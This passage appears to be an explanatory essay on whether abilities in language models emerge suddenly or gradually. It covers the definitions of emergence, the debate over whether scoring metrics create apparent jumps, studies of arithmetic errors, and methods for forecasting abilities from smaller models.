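# Whether understanding in neural networks emerges gradually or suddenly

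## What the question is and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that learns its abilities from examples rather than following instructions written out by a programmer. Researchers disagree about how those abilities emerge. Some measurements show them appearing suddenly, either when engineers build a larger network or when a single network has trained for long enough, while others show the same abilities growing gradually. The answer affects how much warning people would have before a new ability appears. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of software hacking: if models suddenly became able to find and exploit critical flaws at a certain size, people would have a harder time coping than if the ability had grown predictably.

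A single training run can make learning look gradual on one measure and sudden on another. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, on about five trillion pieces and published the records. The model's prediction error fell along what they call "very smooth loss curves". They also tested it on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four possible answers each. On the multiple-choice version, the score started to rise only after about one trillion pieces, a fifth of the way through the run, although the prediction error had been falling steadily until then. The finished model got 54.1 per cent right when the prompt included five worked examples and 49.8 per cent when it included none (blind guessing gives 25). The test set-ups differ, so these scores don't lie on one curve.

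The answer format may be part of the reason. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways of asking the same question. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists labelled options and the model has to predict the right label. In the cloze form, the tester inserts each answer into the text and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answers' words. A model could rate "Paris" as a likely end to a sentence about the capital of France long before it could connect "Paris" with the letter B. So the late rise in the multiple-choice score might reflect new knowledge of the exam subjects or a new ability to answer by letter, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

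### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The OLMoE model has 6.9 billion of them and uses 1.3 billion for any one piece of text. The weights start out random. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the layout of the calculation and the rule for adjusting the weights, and everything else comes from the data.

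A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = −log *p*

With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 4.6 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.01, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. A published loss curve shows the average over a huge number of tokens of every sort, from commas to chemistry terms.

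In one training step the program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − (learning rate) × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where the learning rate is a small number that the engineers set. Then the next batch comes. It is tempting to conclude that nothing sudden can happen in a process built from small steps. But a ball that creeps across a plateau and then rolls off the edge also moves by small amounts at every instant, and a run may contain hundreds of thousands of steps. Whether the landscape of neural network training has many such edges is an empirical matter.

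Most current language models also use attention, which lets the calculation at one token draw on earlier tokens. For each token, the network assigns shares that add up to one to that token and the ones before it, then combines information from them in those proportions. The shares change with each text, but the weights used to compute them stay fixed after training. When the shares follow a regular rule across many texts, such as always drawing on the previous token, researchers call this an attention pattern.

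A network with enough weights can reach a low loss on its training examples by storing the answers, so researchers also test it on examples kept out of training. Correct performance on this held-out data is called generalisation. In the phenomenon called grokking, a small network fits its training examples early and generalises only much later. Results can also depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Two networks built to the same plan but trained with different seeds can end up with different abilities.

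### Many models or one

People make claims of suddenness about two kinds of graph. A scaling curve plots performance against model size or training compute, with one point for each model. A training curve plots one model's performance against the number of training steps. The contrast in the OLMoE run appears on a training curve, whereas most of the public argument about sudden abilities in language models is about scaling curves.

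Training curves and scaling curves are easy to confuse because compute (the total amount of calculation spent on training) increases along both. Muennighoff and colleagues drew their main training curves with compute on the horizontal axis, as a scaling study would. But each point on a scaling curve is a separate model that has finished training. In the often-cited case of three-digit addition, two neighbouring points are models with 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and the smaller one did not grow into the larger.

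A made-up example shows how little training curves and scaling curves constrain each other. Suppose every network learns to add abruptly, a small one at step 900,000 and a large one at step 300,000. If both runs stop at step 500,000, the scaling curve has a jump in it. If they stop at step 1,000,000, the scaling curve is flat, since both networks can add. Now suppose every network improves at addition gradually, but the rate of improvement rises very steeply with size. The scaling curve can then appear to jump even though no training run contained a sudden change.

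OLMoE's engineers lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 100 billion tokens of training. Copies of the model saved earlier in the run never went through this step. A point in the middle of a training curve therefore represents a different model from one trained to completion on that much text.

In real networks, too, the number of training tokens alone doesn't determine when an ability appears. OLMoE starts to do well on multiple-choice MMLU at around a trillion tokens. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, which uses roughly the same compute per token, scored 26.9 per cent after four trillion tokens of pretraining, hardly better than guessing. The two models differ in architecture and training data, and OLMoE stores several times as many weights, so the comparison can't show which difference delayed OLMo 2 1B.

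### What "emergence" can mean

A sudden ability is usually called "emergent", a word whose history has made the debate harder to follow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the term to George Henry Lewes, writing about evolution in 1877. The modern reference point is an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, though it doesn't contain the word.

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that a scientist who has those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that require their own concepts. One of his examples is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and it turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid with twice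 the weight, does so at a tenth of that rate. In theory phosphorus trifluoride must also do so, but nobody had seen it happen at a measurable rate. For sugar, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect it, and chemists treat the shape as fixed. The same laws apply throughout the series and the rate falls gradually, yet the sensible description of sugar differs in kind from that of ammonia.

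Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably displays an entirely new and very beautiful symmetry". He was making three claims at once: that the change is sharp, that nobody could have predicted it, and that it is a change in kind. He soon qualified the second, remarking that scientists in the middle of the nineteenth century could already deduce the regularity of crystals, partly from observation.

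Machine learning adopted the bundle more or less intact. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, used a general definition from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had taken it from Anderson. It describes emergence as occurring when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". For language models, the paper defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and added that one therefore can't predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an ability missing from small models and present in large ones may have developed steadily in between. CSET observes that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at the age of five, and that these could come from many small improvements. *Position* (2023), by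 Rogers and Luccioni, accordingly lists two separate definitions, one requiring only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and the other also requiring that it appear sharply and unpredictably. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that if everyone had used only large models from the beginning, nobody would have seen the small ones fail, and nobody would have thought the same abilities emergent.

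Physics has clear cases in which one of these claims holds and another doesn't. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) uses boiling as an example of a sharp change that isn't a change in kind. Water's density drops abruptly when it turns to steam, but he counts liquid and gas as differing only in degree, because one can be turned into the other without any jump by a suitable route through pressure and temperature. Glasses show the opposite, acquiring new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool. McKenzie treats unpredictability as subjective, because what surprises one person may not surprise another. A sharp change can also be easy to predict, as when water freezes at a known temperature.

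Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that a change is sharp requires closely spaced measurements and a stated axis. Scaling curves normally use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so a rise that looks vertical can cover a tenfold increase in compute. Showing that nobody could predict the change requires forecasts made beforehand. *Position* reports Wei's later observation that performance on some tasks can be extrapolated from models a thousand times smaller, while on others it cannot be extrapolated even from models half the size. A change in kind is the hardest to establish, because scores alone cannot show it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that emergence in the scientific sense carries "no requirement for discontinuity" but does require a simpler description that still predicts what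 the system will do, as the equations of fluid flow predict the behaviour of water without tracking its molecules. They would reserve the word for cases where a model does the task well and also forms such a simplified representation internally.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) agrees that the machine-learning studies never defined emergence precisely, but warns that tying it to the physics concept of a phase transition may be too narrow. For example, large models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which plainly gives them a different range of abilities whether or not it is a phase transition in the technical sense. This seems a fair objection to requiring a discontinuity, but it has less force against Krakauer and colleagues, who require a simpler internal description and not a discontinuity.

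### Score, mechanism and understanding

The question is also ambiguous about what changes. It could be the score, which is calculated from the model's outputs using some metric. It could be the internal mechanism, meaning the circuit, or set of components, that carries out the computation. Or it could be the understanding that observers attribute to the model based on its score and mechanism.

A model can change internally while its test scores stay the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took saved copies of an OLMo 2 model from two points in its training, after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. Both copies scored 3.5 per cent on a mathematics test. The experimenters then trained each copy further, with rewards for correct answers. The earlier copy reached 8.5 per cent at best and the later one 55.0 per cent. So the copies differed in some way that greatly affected what they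 could learn next but didn't show in their original scores. However, these are best results, many of the gains in such runs were temporary, and changes in how a model formats its answers may account for part of them. The experiment also doesn't identify the difference between the copies. The later copy could have partly learned a method for solving the problems, or its weights could merely have been easier to adjust in the right direction.

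Identifying a mechanism requires examining the network's internals. Berti and colleagues propose three checks for an ability: whether a compact circuit tracks it, whether altering that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether a description of the circuit predicts the behaviour well enough to ignore the individual weights. No one has run these checks on most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued as emergent. For those abilities, the claim that something new formed inside the network at a certain size is a guess based on the shape of a graph.

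Understanding is harder still to define, because people don't agree on what it is. A working definition is handling new cases with a general method that connects them. A network could store the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and still fail on sums of three-digit numbers. A network that had learned to add columns and carry would handle both by the same method. Testing on sums held out of training helps tell the two networks apart, though a patchwork of narrow rules might also pass if those sums are too similar to the training ones.

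This sense of the word is close to what Krakauer and colleagues call intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". Their example is a mathematician who explains more and more with a small set of ideas. A calculator may have many efficient routines, but it can't form analogies between them or adapt one to a new purpose. They consider it unproven that language models have more than a calculator's kind of capability, even if they have a great deal of it. One may object that this standard demands elegance, and that a system which reliably handles new cases understands, however untidy its internal workings are. Some philosophers would object instead that no method for handling cases amounts to understanding on its own.

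Even in the working sense, understanding comes in degrees. A method can work for two-digit sums but fail at five digits, or work for addition but have no link to subtraction. Yet observers tend to say either that a model understands arithmetic or that it doesn't. If its understanding grows slowly, that verdict will still flip at whatever point the observer has drawn the line.

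## Sudden abilities in larger models and the effect of the scoring rule

Test designers decide what counts as a correct answer. If they count only perfect answers, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right gets no credit, and its score can stay near zero until it gets almost every digit right. Researchers disagree about how many of the reported jumps in ability come from such scoring rules.

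### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* mostly gathered results that other groups had already published. Its central evidence is eight scaling curves from five families of language models. The testers used few-shot prompting, which means putting one or more solved examples into the prompt before a new question, with no further training. Wei and colleagues counted an ability as absent while models did no better than random guessing.

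Arithmetic is the usual example of a sudden ability. The test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training compute. The score then rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations.

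Models had to be much larger to beat chance on a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected a flaw in the design, perhaps the training on next-token prediction, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later model, PaLM, kept the older design, and its 540-billion-parameter version beat chance.

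The sizes at which abilities first appeared cover an enormous range:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaining from written-out steps in eight-digit addition, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
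| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The size at which an ability appears depends on the training method and the model family as well as the task. Eight-digit addition is harder than three-digit addition, yet a model with 40 million parameters could make progress on it once researchers had trained it to write out the intermediate steps. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason for PaLM's advantage.

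Those 14 tasks come from BIG-bench, which supplied many of the examples. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes it as a list of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. On most of them, scores improved smoothly with size. To pick out the others, the BIG-bench team devised two measures, whose formulas Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reproduce. Line the models up from smallest to largest, and let a "step" be the change in score from one model to the next. Then

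breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √(mean of the squared steps)

Both measures are negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest score does. Suppose six models, from smallest to largest, score 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 62. The typical step is 1, so breakthroughness is 60, while the one large step lowers linearity to 2.4. If the scores climb evenly from 2 to 62, both measures equal 5. But the scores 2, 3, 4, 62, 5 and 6 also give a breakthroughness of 60, and a single outlier in the middle is hardly a breakthrough, so someone still has to look at the curve.

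### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from the metric. Their argument starts from a regularity that researchers have observed many times: the loss on held-out text falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law. For a model with *N* parameters,

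loss = (*N*/*c*)^α

where *c* is a constant and α is a negative number, so that a bigger *N* gives a smaller loss. Since the loss is −log *p*, the probability of the correct token is

*p* = e^(−loss)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer has *L* tokens and the tester gives credit only if the model gets all of them right. If the chance of a mistake on each token doesn't depend on the others,

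accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of five tokens, that gives the following:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the model improves a great deal on each token, but the score barely rises above zero. The score more than doubles between the last two rows, even though the improvement per token is only half as large. The final column approximates a different metric, token edit distance, which is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Ignoring insertions and deletions, the average distance is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises.

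If loss follows an exact power law in model size, the stricter metric shifts the accuracy curve toward larger models on a logarithmic size axis without making it steeper. Since accuracy equals e^(−*L* × loss), requiring five correct tokens instead of one has the same effect as multiplying the loss by five, or shrinking the model by a fixed factor. If the loss halved with every tenfold increase in size, a model would need to be about 200 times larger to score as well on five-token answers as on one-token answers. People who tested models across a thousandfold range of sizes might then see only the upper end of the one-token curve, but both the long flat start and the steep part of the five-token curve.

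Multiple-choice tests need a separate argument, because the answer may be a single token. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, the grade jumps from 0 to 1 when the model's probability for the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this grade with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between the right option's probability and 1. In the same example, the Brier score falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

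This explanation works for one question, but a benchmark averages over many. If some questions are easier than others, models cross the halfway mark on them at different sizes, and the average climbs gradually even under all-or-nothing grading. For the average to jump, models have to cross on many questions at about the same size, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

The number of test questions matters too. At *p* = 0.2, a model gets about one in 3,100 five-token answers right. On a test with a few hundred questions, it will most likely score zero, and an observer may conclude that it has no ability.

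### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on targets of four or five digits showed the familiar jump when they required exact answers, but performance improved smoothly with model size when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model beat chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

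The extra test questions seem to me the more convincing half of this experiment, because they revealed ability under the same strict metric where earlier tests had shown none. The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker. The experiment covers only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a sudden change in that gap would look the same as a steady climb. Edit distance also gives credit for things other than adding, since a guessed digit is right one time in ten and a model can often estimate the first digit of a sum without working out the rest.

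They then examined BIG-bench as a whole, reasoning that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any sensible metric. They calculated the breakthroughness of every published combination of task, metric and model family, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Because a high value only suggests a jump, they also checked a list that Wei had annotated by hand, in which jumps appeared under 4 metrics. Two of these, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 per cent of the cases.

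That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would fall under them whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem in a follow-up test. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored the same models with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also raise the possibility that some jumps are due to chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by their count, with about 40 metrics and 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million), and among so many curves a few will look dramatic by luck.

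Researchers hadn't reported sudden abilities in image-processing networks, so in their last test Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some through their choice of metric. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. Other networks learned to recognise handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters improved steadily, but the share of character sets they got entirely right jumped. These results establish that a metric can create a jump from smooth progress, but not that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim language models lack emergent abilities.

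### Smooth loss beneath flat scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* already contained part of the case against sudden abilities. Its appendix plots both the score and the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score stayed near chance up to about 27 billion parameters. On all six, the loss fell as the model grew, even where the score was flat. So both camps accept that small models make progress that a strict score does not show, but they disagree about how much of the apparent suddenness this explains.

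On three of the tasks, the model had to write out an answer, and the loss curve bends at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post written the year after the paper, Wei highlighted one of these tasks, which involves transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and has a large kink in its loss curve. A power law has no kinks, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the sudden improvement on this task. The bend could reflect a real change between model sizes, or an accident of the particular models trained.

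Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer with a reference text by counting shared words and phrases. Scores on three writing tasks still jumped. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out in their appendix that such metrics aren't linear either, so small errors can still lower a score a lot. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, so an answer with no matching sequence of four scores zero overall. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

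On multiple-choice questions, a smoothly falling loss on the right answer needn't mean that a model is getting closer to choosing it. The model might simply be learning what answers to such questions look like. On the three tasks of this kind, Wei and colleagues found that the loss fell on both right and wrong answers, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The two losses separated only beyond a certain model size, which was where the score rose. Researchers looking for hidden progress on a multiple-choice test should therefore track the gap between the two losses.

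*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar separation in OPT, another family of models, and also looked at training curves. The study compared 12 BIG-bench tasks on which the finished models' scores rose steadily with size against 6 on which they rose suddenly. On those 6 tasks, each model's performance grew smoothly during training, apart from large fluctuations, but accuracy rose steeply once the loss on ordinary text fell below about 2.1. So whether gains look sudden can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training time or loss, as well as on the metric.

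Barez and colleagues argue that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. They cite cases where continuous measures or networks' internals change sharply. For instance, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained from different random seeds can fall into separate clusters even when scored by loss, a continuous measure.

### Whether the strict score is the one that matters

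Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under a metric that gives partial credit, but he argues that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. Koyejo, who works at Stanford, disagrees. He told Quanta Magazine that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The magazine's article illustrates the case for partial credit with a similar sum, saying that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

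I think both are right, about different questions. For someone who needs exact sums, a model that improves from 3 per cent to 77 per cent has gone from useless to fairly useful. But that improvement could come from a steady rise in the reliability of each digit, so it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the models. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether people's own judgements have thresholds of this kind.

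Wei also responded to the objection that a logarithmic size axis squeezes a long climb into a short space. He redrew the arithmetic curve on a linear axis, and the rise between roughly 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Other critics had said that the curve would surely be continuous if someone trained enough models of intermediate size, since one extra parameter can't take a model from guessing to expertise. Wei accepts that this may be true in theory, but argues that scores stay flat below some size and climb above it, and that nobody could have predicted the climb by extending the flat part. This defends the claim that emergence is unpredictable but gives up the claim that it is strictly discontinuous, which is a considerable retreat from the original paper's comparison of emergence to a phase transition.

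The computer scientist Boaz Barak defends the strict score on different grounds in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. A tester could lower an arbitrary hurdle, but Barak argues that many real tasks have hurdles built in. A long chain of reasoning works only if every step is correct, and one wrong step can lead to others. The formula *p*^*L* then describes the chance of completing the task itself, and changing the metric would not make a proof with a wrong step useful.

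He adds that to forecast success from the reliability of the steps, a researcher has to know what the steps are, and for an unsolved task people often don't. They might predict a larger model's loss precisely and still be unable to list the new tasks it will manage. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, complained to Quanta Magazine that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. A smooth curve found afterwards helps with forecasting only if someone can use it to predict the score that people care about.

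### How newer models get sums wrong

The formula *p*^*L* assumes that a mistake on one token doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that this is false, but that the approximation still reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Two studies from 2026 let us judge how inaccurate the assumption is, at least for models released in 2025 or earlier.

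Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave language models pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

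One is a slip over a borderline carry. In 10 + 19, the right-hand column adds up to 9, so there is nothing to carry. A model that carries anyway will begin its answer with a 3. Language models write the leftmost digit first, so they have to decide whether to carry before they reach the column that determines it. To test whether these slips are independent, Bie and colleagues picked problems, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 borderline columns and excluded answers that had gone wrong in other ways. If slips are independent and occur with probability *s* at each borderline column, the chance of a perfect answer is (1 − *s*)¹⁵. The same assumption also predicts where the first slip should tend to fall. The predictions were often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's smaller models. Several models slipped less often than expected at the last borderline column.

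So something like *p*^*L* does hold for carrying, but with an exponent of 15 for a 75-digit sum. The exponent should be the number of hard steps in the problem, and the length of the answer is a poor estimate of that number.

The other common mistake is misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding, ruining the whole answer at once. For most of the models, the edit distances of wrong answers fell into two groups, with carrying errors a few digits away from the correct sum and misaligned answers far from it. Misalignment also varies with how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was noticeably more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three. It therefore sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones, which can't happen if each extra digit adds an independent risk of error.

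Misalignment can undermine the derivation because it makes errors in different digits occur together. A model might line up the numbers correctly half the time and then always get a five-digit sum right, but otherwise produce digits no better than random. It would get 55 per cent of all digits right. If its errors were independent, about 5 per cent of its answers would be perfect, but in fact about 50 per cent would be. If larger models in the same family abruptly learn to line numbers up, exact-match accuracy and edit distance will both change abruptly, because the change is in the models rather than the metric.

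Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, reject the independent formula outright for the tasks they studied, saying that it doesn't fit the data well. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up over a long problem, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2 it takes a simple form. For a problem of length *c*,

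accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If this formula and the one for independent errors both give 63 per cent accuracy at length 50, then at length 10 accuracy is 91 per cent with independent errors and almost 100 per cent with accumulating ones. At length 100, it is 40 per cent with independent errors and 22 per cent with accumulating ones. When errors accumulate, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply.

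They tested the full formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well on nearly all of them but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. When they made Pro follow a prescribed digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted again, and they suggest that Pro had been switching between methods for numbers of different lengths. That is plausible, though a formula with two free parameters can fit many declining curves.

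The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues found that slips of one kind were independent after excluding answers that had failed in other ways, whereas Raju and Netrapalli fitted overall accuracy, which counts every kind of failure. Both varied the length of the problem and kept the model fixed, so neither measured how accuracy changes with model size. But the accumulation formula also has a threshold. If the noise rate fell smoothly with size in a family of models, accuracy on long problems would stay near zero and then climb steeply, without any sudden change in the models and even if errors were not independent.

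## Whether jumps can be predicted from smaller models

Whether people could have predicted a rise in scores depends on what they could infer from the models they had at the time, not on how steep the rise is. In the example of five-token answers, exact-match accuracy climbs steeply from 3 per cent to 77 per cent, but someone who knew how fast the loss per token was falling could have calculated the climb while accuracy was still near zero. A slow rise can also surprise people if scores first stay at chance over a long range of model sizes.

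Researchers can use forecasts to test whether an ability grows gradually while its score stays flat. If it does, some measurement on small models should detect the growth, and extrapolating that measurement should predict the model size at which the score will rise.

### Counting rare successes

The most direct approach is to give a small model a huge number of attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called PassUntil. The model chooses tokens with some randomness, so its answers vary, and it keeps answering the same question until it gets one right or has made about 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

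Their formula for the success rate is close to the earlier one for exact-match accuracy. For a model with *N* parameters,

success rate = e^(−*cN*^(−α))

where *c* and α are positive constants for the task. The formula implies that −log(success rate) shrinks by the same factor every time the model doubles in size. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 22,000 attempts and one with 200 million once in 3,000. The value of −log(success rate) has fallen from 10 to 8, so each doubling removes a fifth of it. At about 100 billion parameters, the success rate would be 34 per cent. Two models that both look useless on an ordinary test are enough to fix the whole curve, if the formula holds.

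Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on code mixed with general text. They forecast the largest model's success rate from the smaller models' results, using either a single curve for the whole test or a separate curve for each question.

| Task | Training data | Actual rate | Forecast, single curve | Forecast, curve per question |
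| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | Code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | Code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The abstract highlights the best of these results, an error of 0.05 per cent on programming, but the same method was off by 19 per cent on the film task. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in scale, since the largest model was 1.6 times the size of the next one and took roughly 2.6 times as much compute to train. The largest model still named the film correctly only about once in 380 attempts, so the forecast for that task stayed within what would normally look like the flat part of the curve. The experiment is good evidence that success rates rise steadily before a score visibly moves,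 but it doesn't establish that the same curve continues through the jump.

For eight other tasks, Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the results but made no forecasts. These tasks require a model to learn patterns from examples designed to be unlike ordinary text. On five of them, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

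Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits the whole answer, so growth is slower than the formula predicts, not faster. They suggest that a model may contain two or more circuits that can solve the task. One that improves slowly with size would produce most of the successes in small models, and another that improves faster would produce most of them in larger ones. A two-circuit formula fitted the curves better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. If they are right, a small model's rare successes may come from a different mechanism than the one that makes a large model good at the task.

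### Plotting scores against loss

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead plotted test scores against the loss in pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, rather than against model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved copies during training, and tested those copies on 12 tasks. Copies with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size.

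Du and colleagues found that scores on eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four tasks, so their scores gave no sign of the improvement that came at lower loss.

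The bend remained when they scored the two exam tests by the probability of the right option, which is a continuous metric. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this improvement was meaningless. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so lower is better. A model can halve its average score without learning anything about the questions, by going from always being certain of option A (1.5) to giving every option a probability of 0.25 (0.75). They suspect that something similar happened when the 2023 *Mirage* paper made jumps vanish by switching to the Brier score, and that only the largest model there did better than giving every option the same probability. That depends on their guess about how the *Mirage* paper scaled its scores.

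This is a serious objection to the claim that the choice of metric explains every jump. But scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, so the result doesn't show an abrupt change. Learning to answer by letter probably doesn't fully explain the bend, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format to MMLU, rose from the start. Du and colleagues report only exact-match scores on GSM8K, so rare successes could have been increasing there unnoticed.

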